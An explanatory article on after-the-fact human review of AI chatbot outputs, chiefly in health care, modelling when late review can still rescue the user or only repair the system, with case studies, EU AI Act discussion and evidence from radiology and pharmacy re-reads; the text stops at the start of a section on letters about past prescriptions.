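# Reviewing AI outputs after people have acted on them: what late human oversight can and cannot catch

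## What is after-the-fact review, and how does it differ from other human oversight?

After-the-fact review is a form of human oversight in which a person examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output after it has reached the user, who may already have acted on it. With some health chatbots and tutoring assistants, the user gets an answer at once and a professional reviews the exchange hours or days later.

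Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a health chatbot at 11 p.m. whether he can have ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot wrongly replies that the usual dose is fine, although the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. He takes two tablets. At 9 a.m. a clinician reads the exchange and sees the mistake. She can phone him to tell him to take no more, and she can report the fault. The phone call is an attempt at *rescue*, which means preventing or reducing harm to the person who received the faulty output. The report is a step towards *system repair*, which means changing or withdrawing the AI system so that later users do not encounter the same fault. Rescue and system repair need separate evidence, because a service can fix its faults promptly and still reach nobody in time.

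### What each arrangement costs

A clinician could also have been involved earlier. Under *approval before release*, the service holds the output until a human accepts or edits it. Under *live supervision*, a human watches the exchange as it happens and can step in. Either might have stopped the man from taking the two tablets. But approval would have made him wait for an answer until a clinician got to his question, quite possibly the next morning, and live supervision would have required a clinician to be working at 11 p.m.

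Live supervision takes a lot of staff time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment, and one of seven board-certified internists watched each chat live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The internists were to stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

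None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%, and clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. A doctor also had to watch every chat from start to finish. Because the chats required screen-sharing, the team enrolled only people with a device other than a phone, and roughly 7% of those enrolled still could not finish because of device problems.

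The French health insurer Alan has tried a looser arrangement. Its chatbot, Mo, answers members' medical questions immediately, and a general practitioner (GP) must review each message within 15 minutes. The GP can hide a bad message and must then take over the conversation. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week trial in which the median reply time was 0.2 minutes in chats where Alan offered Mo and 4.8 minutes where doctors answered alone. Patients in the Mo group wrote back after a median of 1.1 minutes, so a GP who took the full 15 minutes would be reviewing advice that the patient had probably replied to long before. Mo worked only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., within the hours when Alan's doctors were on duty, so the doctors' schedules still limited when members could use it.

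CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore, is a clear case of after-the-fact review. Patients and their relatives ask about cataract surgery and get an answer, marked as unverified, in about nine seconds on average. A doctor or a patient coordinator then checks it. If the operating doctor has not responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) found that the check came 160 minutes later on average, though the delay varied widely. Seven experts covered 1,992 messages over 24 weeks without having to monitor the chats live.

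With after-the-fact review, users get an answer before it has been checked, but they still have to wait to learn whether it is right. In an earlier pilot, *CataractBot* (2024), people were content to wait when their question wasn't urgent, but when it was, they checked the unverified answer on Google.

### A gate or a switch

People who write about AI oversight usually distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask whether the process would produce an output if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is *constitutive*. If the output appears by default and the human can only prevent, change or override it, the human is *corrective*. A computer that acts only on approval and a computer that allows a few seconds for a veto are next to each other on a standard scale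 of automation, but only the second would act if the operator fell asleep.

Baum and Laux then divide corrective oversight by time. In the *synchronous* mode, a human monitors operations as they happen and can intervene immediately. In the *asynchronous* mode, a human reviews logs daily or weekly and changes the system's future behavior. (They add an *anticipatory* mode, in which people set the system's limits before it runs.) The difference between synchronous and asynchronous depends on whether the human can still act before a decision takes effect, not on how many hours pass. If a clerk reviews a day's decisions in the evening and the office sends them out only afterwards, Baum and Laux call that synchronous with latency.

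After-the-fact review is asynchronous under that distinction. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, including Baum, 2026) classifies university tutors' review of anonymised chatbot logs the same way.

The taxonomy fits those tutors better than it fits the clinician with a telephone. Because the logs carried no names, a tutor could help to improve later answers but could not go back to the student who had received a bad one. Baum and Laux hold that asynchronous oversight acts on the decision process and never on the individual decision. The clinician indeed cannot unsend the 11 p.m. answer, but she can still change what happens as a result. At the Bangalore hospital, a doctor's correction goes first to the patient who asked, a step that has no place in the taxonomy. If a senior surgeon later selects the correction, it also goes into the knowledge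 base from which the chatbot draws its answers, a step the taxonomy does cover.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the distinction between rescue and system repair. It defines "real-time oversight" as halting or overriding single outputs before harm occurs, and "systemic oversight" as recalibrating, redesigning or retraining a system to prevent future harm. But it limits real-time oversight to continuous monitoring, so a phone call made ten hours after the output but before the harm fits neither category.

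### Approval under another name: g-AMIE

"Asynchronous" can also describe approval before release, as in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which calls its arrangement "asynchronous oversight". A reader could easily mistake this for late review.

The g-AMIE system is a version of AMIE that interviews the patient but must not offer an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. A separate AI agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician opens both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either signs off on the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The process is asynchronous only in that the physician need not be present during the interview. No diagnosis or plan should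 reach the patient without the physician's signature, and Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, even if it becomes routine.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scripted scenarios. Trained actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician with limited experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give individual advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing whether a human or g-AMIE had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

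g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures. It covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for the scenarios, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases by an automated rating, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the less experienced physicians. The reviewing physicians accepted its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took them about 60% of the time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Approval therefore saved some physician time, though far from all of it.

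It is less clear how much the physicians' editing helped. Their edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent raters judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. However, the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the physicians, who had no special training for the task, and the raters may have had different purposes for the note in mind. They may well be right, but a gate only ensures that a human makes the decision and doesn't guarantee a better one.

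The comparison with clinicians deserves less weight than it might seem from the numbers, because the study used actors and constructed cases with known answers, and the clinicians had to withhold advice they are trained to give. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the result as a measure of how the professions perform in practice.

The gate does not cover the interview itself, which reaches the patient without a physician's approval. Raters found g-AMIE free of individual advice in 90.0% of consultations and judged none of the remaining cases a definite breach. But if g-AMIE did give such advice, the physician would learn of it from the transcript, after the patient had read it. The interview therefore also relies on after-the-fact review.

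### From the output to the remedy

In the example of the man with the bad back, two periods begin when the answer appears on his screen. *Time to harm* ends when nobody can prevent the damage any longer. *Review delay* ends when a reviewer has reached a decision and contacted him. Reviewers can rescue him only if the review delay is shorter than the time to harm. (Content moderators use a similar measure, *takedown delay*, which is the time from the posting of content to its removal.) The man may also avoid harm whatever the reviewers do, for example if he distrusts the chatbot and asks a pharmacist.

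A human then has to see the exchange. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that a human reviews. It can be high in a small service; the experts in Bangalore, for example, verified 91.71% of responses. A service with millions of users has to choose which outputs to review. It can draw a *random sample*, in which each output has a known probability of being picked by chance, or a *risk-ranked sample* of outputs that a rule or model scores as likely to be harmful. It can also raise an *alert*, a signal that sends one case to a named person for prompt attention. The *positive predictive value* of alerts is the share that turn out to concern a real problem.

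The reviewer next reads the output. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer recognises as harmful when shown them. The reviewer then has to make a decision, and CataractBot makes that step explicit by asking the doctor whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the doctor answers "No", CataractBot tells the patient to expect a correction, which the experts supplied 1.6 minutes later on average. The reviewer also needs a working way to reach the person affected. Alan's GPs can contact a patient directly in an urgent case, but a reviewer of anonymous logs cannot. The final step is the remedy, which may be an instruction to the man to stop the tablets or have a blood test, and a change to the system's instructions or knowledge base.

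Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far apart rescue and system repair can lie. Let coverage be 10% and the detection rate 70%, and let half of the detected cases allow contact in time. The share of harmful outputs that end in a timely warning is

0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.035,

or 3.5%. Now let the same fault recur with 50 users. The probability that reviewers notice it at least once is

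1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.70)^50 ≈ 0.97.

The same reviewers, doing the same work, reach about one in 29 affected users but almost certainly discover the fault. On average, they find it at around its fourteenth occurrence, after some users have already encountered it. Even these figures are too favorable, because the calculation assumes that every reading is independent, when a reviewer who overlooks a subtle error once will probably overlook it again. It also measures only whether someone notices the fault, not whether anyone fixes it.

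### Does late review meet a legal duty of oversight?

The European Union's AI Act covers the two benefits in separate articles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able, among other things, to disregard or override an output and to interrupt the system. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies with the Act.

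Late review suits Article 72 well because it produces the evidence of recurring faults that the provider needs. It is doubtful that late review alone can satisfy Article 14, though the Act does not limit oversight to people who approve every output. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer in the Article's sense holds a corrective position and need not take part in each decision. The overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day without judgement does not meet that standard. Someone who reviews outputs the next morning could meet it where harm takes days to develop. If the harm happens before then, she can reduce the risk only for later users, and the provider would need another safeguard for the original user.

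Providers do not have to settle the question yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Parliament and the Council postponed these deadlines in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 72 is in a separate chapter from Article 14, but it also covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before those dates.

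## Which harms can still be prevented by the time a human looks?

The clinician who reads the 11 p.m. answer about ibuprofen the next morning can help the man only if every step from review to remedy succeeds. For a user who will come to harm unless someone steps in, the chance of rescue is therefore

coverage × detection rate × timing × remedy,

where *timing* is the chance that review and contact come before the harm, and *remedy* is the chance that the reviewer's advice or action then prevents or reduces it.

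Preventing harm depends on the share of harmful outputs that people review. A service that reviews a random 5% of all outputs will review about 5% of the harmful ones, while a good risk ranking can raise that share with the same staff. The detection rate depends on the information available to the reviewer as well as her skill. A remedy can also be useful if it only reduces the harm. *Failure to follow medication changes made at hospital discharge* cites a study in which 11% of elderly patients were harmed by their medicines after leaving hospital. The researchers judged 27% of those harms preventable and 33% "ameliorable", meaning that better care could have made them milder or shorter. A model that counted only complete prevention would leave out the second group.

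Multiplying the four numbers gives the correct result if each one describes only the cases that got past the step before. The detection rate, for example, must be measured among harmful outputs that someone reviewed, and the timing among those that the reviewer recognised. A service will usually have only overall averages, and multiplying those is safe only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half the harmful outputs are blatant and act fast, and reviewers recognise 90% of them, but in time to prevent harm in only 10% of those cases. The other half are subtle and slow, and reviewers recognise 30% of them, in time in 90% of those cases. The average rates are 60% for detection and 50% for timing, which multiply to 30%. The true figure is the average of 9% and 27%, or 18%, which is lower because the errors that reviewers recognise most often are the ones they are usually too late to prevent.

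### The race between harm and review

Timing is the factor that sets late review apart from other oversight, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of it. Let the time to harm have a mean of h hours and the review delay a mean of r hours. Assume that the two are independent and that both follow an exponential distribution, which means that the event is equally likely to happen in the next minute however long one has already waited. Harm then arrives at a rate of 1/h per hour and review at a rate of 1/r. Review wins the race at time t if it comes at that moment and the harm has not yet come. Adding this up over every possible t gives

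∫₀^∞ (1/r)e^(−t/r) × e^(−t/h) dt = (1/r) ÷ (1/r + 1/h) = h/(h + r).

In other words, the chance that review comes first is its share of the combined rate.

Suppose review happens after 24 hours on average, and the times to review and to harm are independent and exponentially distributed. If a harm takes 14 days (336 hours) on average, the chance that review comes first is 336/(336 + 24), or 93%. The chance is 4/28, or 14%, for a harm that takes four hours on average, and 1/25, or 4%, for one that takes an hour.

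Even 14% may be far too high. Suppose the service reviews every case exactly 24 hours after the output. If the time until a harm happens is exponentially distributed with a mean of h hours, the chance that it has not happened by the review is e^(−24/h). This is 93% for the 14-day harm, about 0.25% for the four-hour harm, and effectively zero for the one-hour harm.

The average delay is 24 hours in both versions, but the chance of reaching someone with a four-hour harm in time differs by a factor of more than fifty. When review delays are exponential, about 15% of reviews happen within the first four hours, but these make up about 69% of the reviews that come before the harm. Reviews that come before the harm happen after 3.4 hours on average. When every review takes a full day, none happen that early. Real services will fall somewhere between these two cases. If reviewers start at 9 a.m.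 on weekdays, they may read a message sent at 8:50 within minutes, while one sent on Friday evening waits more than sixty hours. For urgent cases, the most important measure is the share of reviews a service completes within one hour, four hours and so on, which the average delay doesn't show.

Variation in the review delay can also make review less effective. If a harm reliably occurs 30 hours after the output, a fixed review at 24 hours is in time for everyone, but reviews with exponentially distributed delays averaging 24 hours are in time for only 71%. The delays before review and before harm can also be related. Reviewers who take urgent cases first are in time more often than the formula implies, while a service whose users run into trouble at night, when no reviewer is working, is in time less often.

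An average time to harm can mislead in the same way. *The post-marketing safety of venlafaxine* examined reports of side effects from that antidepressant. The mean time to onset was 494 days, but the median was 72.5 days, and 39% of the events came within the first 30 days. If onset times had followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, only 6% would have come that early. A few very late events made the mean much longer than the time to onset for most patients.

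Now the whole product. Take the 14-day harm, and let coverage be 5%, the detection rate 60% and the remedy 80%:

0.05 × 0.60 × 0.93 × 0.80 ≈ 0.022.

About 2% of the people who would otherwise come to harm are rescued, even though review is in time for nearly all of them. If the service raises coverage to 80% and changes nothing else, that share rises to about 36%. For the four-hour harm, the same increase brings rescue to only 5.5% if review delays are exponential and about 0.1% if every review takes 24 hours. No factor can make up for another that is close to zero, so a service that wants to rescue more people has to know which factor is limiting rescue, and that depends largely on the kind of harm.

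| Kind of harm | Example | Is rescue available? | Is system repair available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and irreversible | An overdose, a suicidal crisis | Seldom, unless review takes minutes or a few hours | Yes |
| Slow and reversible | An unsuitable repeat prescription | Usually, if a reviewer sees the case | Yes |
| Repeated | One fault that affects many users | Only for users whose harm is still to come | Yes, and this is the main benefit |
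| Cumulative | Growing dependence on a chatbot | Perhaps, if someone reviews the user's history | Perhaps, through changes of design |
| Absent from the record | A missing blood test, an action taken offline | Not from the record alone | Not from the record alone |

The kinds overlap. A repeated fault, for example, may do fast or slow harm to each person it affects.

### Fast harm

Suppose that a woman realises she has accidentally taken too much paracetamol (acetaminophen), asks a chatbot whether she should worry, and is wrongly told no. An effective antidote, acetylcysteine, helps the liver neutralise a toxic breakdown product of the drug, but it works best early. *A cost effectiveness analysis of the preferred antidotes for acute paracetamol poisoning* uses pooled data in which 13 of 315 patients (4%) who got the antidote within 10 hours developed serious liver damage, compared with 67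 of 322 (about a fifth) who got it between 10 and 24 hours. Six of those 67 died.

Licata, Minissale and colleagues (2022), in *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury*, reviewed 34 studies and concluded that treatment lowers mortality if it starts within 8 hours and no later than 24. An early study of 100 patients in their review found no benefit from treatment started after 15 hours. Most of this evidence is observational, and people who reach hospital late may differ from those who come early, so delay may not explain the whole difference in outcomes.

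A next-morning review could still help this woman, but less than a review at midnight would have. With paracetamol, the remedy becomes less effective hour by hour, so timing and remedy are not separate factors. The simple model assumes instead that the remedy works equally well until harm arrives at a single moment. A service would have to estimate how well the remedy works after the delay its reviewers actually achieve.

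Most people who overdose seek help without waiting for a reviewer. *Low rates of hepatotoxicity among Asian patients with paracetamol overdose* reports that 1,024 patients reached hospital after a median of 4.5 hours and received the antidote after a median of 6.5 hours. But hospital figures only include people who sought help. The woman in the example may stay at home because the chatbot reassured her, and a late call could then be the only warning she gets.

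A suicidal crisis may leave far less time to intervene. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. For 47.6% of them, the attempt came within ten minutes of the first thought of suicide in that crisis, and for 74.4% it came within ten minutes of the decision. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found that the whole process took a median of 30 minutes among patients in India. The review *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) concludes that intervening between the decision and the act is often impossible, even for clinicians.

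Next-day review can still be useful here, because the Innsbruck group also found a smaller cluster of patients who had been thinking of suicide for a day or more. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) covers 2,274 people who came to emergency departments in Iwate, Japan, after an attempt. Suicidal thoughts had begun the same day in 59.7%, two to seven days before in 21.6% and more than a week before in 18.6%.

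People whose suicidal thoughts had lasted longest were also in the most danger. In Iwate, 3.3% of those whose thoughts had lasted more than a week died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. About half of the longer-lasting group had consulted somebody beforehand, compared with 31% of those whose thoughts began the same day. Deisenhammer and colleagues likewise found stronger suicidal intent in patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes. A reviewer who reads the log the next day is therefore too late for most people in such a crisis, but those she can still reach are disproportionately the ones most at risk of dying.

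These studies give only a rough estimate of the time to harm, because they rely on survivors' memories and measure from the first suicidal thought. A user who writes to a chatbot partway through a crisis has less time left than the reported totals.

Some services have tried to speed up human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone ChatGPT may notify if they appear to be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case before any notification goes out, and the company aims to do this in under an hour. According to *When?*, a page by Harvard's Means Matter, 71% of people in a study of near-fatal suicide attempts had acted within an hour of deciding. An hour is still early enough for many of the longer crises, and for users who write before they have decided anything. ChatGPT also urges the user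 to reach out to the contact straight away, without waiting for the review.

In all these cases, people can still repair the system. If the chatbot gave the woman with the overdose a wrong answer, a reviewer who finds the error two days later can still help prevent the next person who asks from getting the same answer.

### Slow harm

An unsuitable repeat prescription usually leaves a reviewer more time to prevent harm. Suppose an AI service renews an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a man who also takes two kinds of blood-pressure medicine, a diuretic and a renin-angiotensin inhibitor such as an ACE inhibitor. The three drugs together can reduce blood flow through the kidneys enough to injure them.

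Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, followed 41,904 Japanese patients who had an NSAID painkiller added to two blood-pressure drugs. The rate of acute kidney injury was 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 9.6 in patients on the blood-pressure drugs alone. Only 54 patients developed it while taking the combination, which most took only briefly. Most such prescriptions would therefore do no visible harm whether or not anyone reviewed them.

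*Time until onset of acute kidney injury by combination therapy* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, analyzed side-effect reports. Among patients who were harmed, the injury came a median of seven days after they added the painkiller to a renin-angiotensin inhibitor, and nine days after they added it to a diuretic. The 14-day example above is roughly consistent with these figures, because an exponential delay with a mean of 14 days has a median of 9.7 days.

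The exponential distribution overstates the share of injuries that occur after the review, though. The researchers fitted a Weibull distribution, which has an extra "shape" parameter. When this parameter is 1, the risk stays constant over time, as in the exponential case. When it is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then falls. For the painkiller added to a renin-angiotensin inhibitor, the value was 0.48. With that shape and a median of seven days, about 24% of the injuries occur within the first day, so a review at 24 hours would precede about 76% of them. Under an exponential distribution with the same median, it would precede about 91%.

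That estimate rests on 60 reported cases, and doctors don't report every injury. It is also too strict, because the kidneys often recover if the patient stops the painkiller soon after the injury begins. Using 76% instead of 93% in the full product lowers the rescue rate only from 2.2% to 1.8%. For slow harm, a service gains much more by reviewing more of the right cases than by reviewing them a few hours sooner.

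Some medicines cause harm sooner. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones* quotes a US regulator's briefing on harms from these antibiotics. The mean time to onset was 5.4 days, but in 48% of cases the harm began after one or two doses. A service that assumed every prescription was slow to cause harm would review many of these patients' cases too late.

Advice that involves no prescription can also do slow harm. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet and then took sodium bromide for three months. He went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. The Jerusalem Post reports that he had wanted to give up table salt, and that ChatGPT had suggested bromide as a replacement without a specific health warning. A reviewer who read the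 exchange the next day, or even the next month, would probably have had time to stop him, but no reviewer saw it.

### One fault, many users

When the same fault recurs, there is a separate time limit for preventing harm to each affected user, but reviewers need to notice the fault only once to start fixing the system. How many users it affects before reviewers first notice it depends on how the service chooses outputs for review.

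Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used written case descriptions to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), this was the tool's first independent safety evaluation. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department immediately.

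For a real patient with one of these conditions, a review the next day would probably come too late, since the patient might still be at home because of the advice. But fixing the system could still protect many later users. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 40 million American adults use the tool for health advice each day. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that it continually updates the model. The 52% figure comes from constructed cases and does not estimate how many users were harmed, but with that many users, even a much rarer fault would affect many people.

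When a harm develops slowly, finding a repeated fault can also prevent harm that the four-factor product leaves out. Once reviewers know what to look for, the service can search its logs for everyone who received the same answer, including users whose exchanges no reviewer had opened. With the 14-day harm, about 81% of the users who got the answer three days earlier would still be unharmed. For them, the search raises coverage from a few per cent to nearly 100%, provided the service can identify and contact them.

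### Harm that builds up

Someone can slowly come to depend on a chatbot even when every reply is accurate and kind. A reviewer who reads any one of those replies will rightly approve it. The detection rate misses this harm because it counts only harmful outputs, and time to harm has no clear starting point.

The evidence that ordinary chatbot use harms people in this way is recent and mixed. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 participants answered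 that survey. The benefit was larger for people with older accounts but did not vary with daily time spent on AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant may become more embedded in a person's routine over the years.

The effect is small, and the break did not significantly change participants' emotional state. Loneliness is also different from dependence, but a four-week study by Fang and colleagues measured both. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, though loneliness may have led to heavier use as much as the reverse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming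 than the companion.

If a harm of this kind does occur, a one-day delay in review hardly matters, because the person's habits have formed over months. Rescue may well be possible, since two weeks away from AI made a measurable difference. But the reviewer would have to look at one person's use over a long period, which a random sample of single outputs doesn't show. System repair is also harder to define, because there is no wrong answer to correct. The provider would have to change how the chatbot behaves over many conversations, for example by having it encourage users to ask a friend or colleague.

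### Harm that leaves no trace in the record

A reviewer can examine every output and still miss a harm if the record doesn't contain the relevant fact. Patients on ACE inhibitors need regular blood tests of their kidney function and potassium, and *Structure and Content of Drug Monitoring Advices Included in Discharge Letters* notes that about a third are not tested even once a year. Suppose an AI service renews such a prescription after the patient reports feeling well. The conversation looks faultless to the reviewer because it doesn't show that the last blood test was three years ago, or that the patient's potassium is dangerously high.

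Chat logs also may not show what users do outside the chat. A log might have shown a reviewer that ChatGPT had mentioned sodium bromide, but not that the man had since ordered some and was eating it every day. Likewise, a reviewer may see that a patient promised the chatbot to see a doctor, but not that the patient never went.

In the model, the detection rate for such cases is close to zero, so higher coverage and faster review do not make rescue more likely. System repair also fails, because reviewers cannot report a fault they cannot see. For either rescue or repair, the service needs information from elsewhere, such as laboratory results, pharmacy records, or the patient's reply to a message a week later asking what happened.

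## What happens when clinicians check one another's decisions hours later?

Hospitals and insurers relied on after-the-fact review long before chatbots existed. In many emergency departments, the doctor on duty at night reads an X-ray and sends the patient home, and a radiologist reads the same image the next morning. Pharmacists check some prescriptions after patients have started taking them, and researchers have searched medical records for warning signs that doctors missed. These practices provide measured values for parts of the rescue formula, including how often anyone acts once a reviewer has found a problem.

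### X-rays and scans re-read the next day

At Asan Medical Center in Seoul, trainee radiologists often read emergency CT and MRI scans first, especially at night. Emergency doctors act on the trainee's report, and a senior radiologist later issues the final one. Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, studied discharged patients whom the hospital recalled because the two reports differed. There were 759 recalls among 171,419 cases over eight years, or 0.4%. The median gap between the two reports was nine hours.

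Of the 686 patients whom the hospital could follow, 21.4% needed admission. Son and colleagues counted an adverse outcome in 6.0%: 40 patients had a delayed operation, and one went into intensive care. None died in hospital within 30 days. The researchers left out 73 recalled patients, almost one in ten, whom they lost track of, so the true number harmed may be higher.

Patients whose final report took more than nine hours needed admission more often than other patients (24.4% vs. 17.2%), and the difference remained after the team adjusted for the type of illness and scan. Adverse outcomes were no more common after late reports, but 41 cases are too few to rule out even a large effect of delay.

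Patients have often gone home by the time a correction arrives. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, followed 28 misread images, out of 18,185, that doctors in two Toronto emergency departments considered clinically significant. The median correction took 4.8 hours, and 19 of the 28 patients had left before theirs came. The doctors reached every patient by phone, and six needed surgical treatment. The doctors thought the error had caused five patients more pain and made three more ill, with no lasting effect on any of them. However, the same doctors chose which cases to log and judged the harm, and they may have left some cases out.

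Plain X-rays produce many more disagreements, but few of them matter. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) covers 16,111 X-rays that emergency doctors in West Virginia read while no radiologist was available. In the morning, radiologists disagreed with 6.5% of the readings. Three quarters of these disagreements required no action, and most of the rest needed only a phone call. Twenty led to a return visit, about one for every 800 X-rays re-read. Two of the misses were serious. Both were small pneumothoraces (air leaking into the space around the lung), and neither patient appeared to suffer lasting harm.

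Staff at a hospital with more patients had more trouble contacting them. *Accuracy of radiographic readings in the emergency department* (2010) covers nine years and roughly 152,000 X-rays at a trauma center. Radiologists found errors that might require an urgent change of treatment in 85 cases, or 0.056%. Staff called 109 patients back for further treatment and told five of them to come immediately by ambulance. Ten other patients had returned on their own before anyone contacted them. Staff sent certified letters to 260 people and had no contact details for 178.

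The low rates of harm are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how many people the second reading protected, because none of these studies has a comparison group whose misread images were never re-read. Even without a second reading, many missed fractures would do little damage in a day or two, and some patients would come back because they were still in pain. The studies also treat the radiologist's reading as correct, so an abnormality that both readers missed does not count as an error.

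At an orthopedic hospital in Milan, surgeons read the night's X-rays without a radiologist, and a radiologist checked them in the morning. In *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026) compared recalls before and after the hospital gave the surgeons AI software that marks possible fractures. The share of patients recalled after the morning check went from 0.22% to 0.18%, a difference that could easily be chance. Over both periods, the check changed the treatment of only 16 of 28,655 patients, and none of them needed an operation that the surgeons had not already planned. The surgeons made so few important errors that even a useful tool could hardly have shown a benefit. The radiologist could also see the software's marks, so the second reading was no longer fully independent of the first.

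Late review can also lead a hospital to shorten its delays. Around the time of the Toronto study, the radiology department set a four-hour target for final reports during the day and brought in senior radiologists outside normal hours. Friedman and colleagues report that the share of daytime CT scans meeting the target rose from 17% to 76%. Later patients benefited from faster final reports even if their first readings were just as likely to be wrong as before.

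### Prescriptions checked after the first dose

Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes a drug at 10 p.m., a nurse gives it at once, and a pharmacist notices the next morning that the dose was twice what it should be. The pharmacist can have the next dose reduced and ask the ward to watch for side effects. That is enough if the danger comes from weeks of treatment, but it helps much less with fluoroquinolone antibiotics, which can do harm after one or two doses.

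The pharmacist also depends on somebody else to change the prescription. In *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues (2025) compared how often prescribing errors at a Dutch hospital were corrected after advice from the ward team's own pharmacist and after advice from a substitute who knew that group of patients less well. The resolution rate is useful, but an error can count as resolved even if the patient has already taken several wrong doses.

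Some hospitals have moved the check earlier. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* compares usual hospital care with two ways of involving pharmacists sooner. In one, a pharmacist took the child's medication history soon after the child arrived in the emergency department. In the other, specially trained pharmacists also charted the medicines at that point. The comparison includes only children who arrived between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when pharmacists were working, so it can't show what happens to children who arrive at night, when a late check is most likely.

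Outside hospitals, pharmacists have often reviewed prescriptions mainly to teach the people who wrote them. For *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)*, a pharmacist worked backwards through the consultation notes of ten trainee GPs until she had about 100 prescribed items from each. In a randomised trial, *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system*, pharmacists screened handwritten prescriptions every month, and prescribers received letters and league tables comparing them with their colleagues. A patient on a week's antibiotics has finished the course by the end of a month, so monthly screening must mostly benefit later patients and people on long-term medicines.

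These studies count prescribing errors or corrections, so they don't show how many patients had already been harmed or would have been harmed without the pharmacist.

### Letters about past prescriptions

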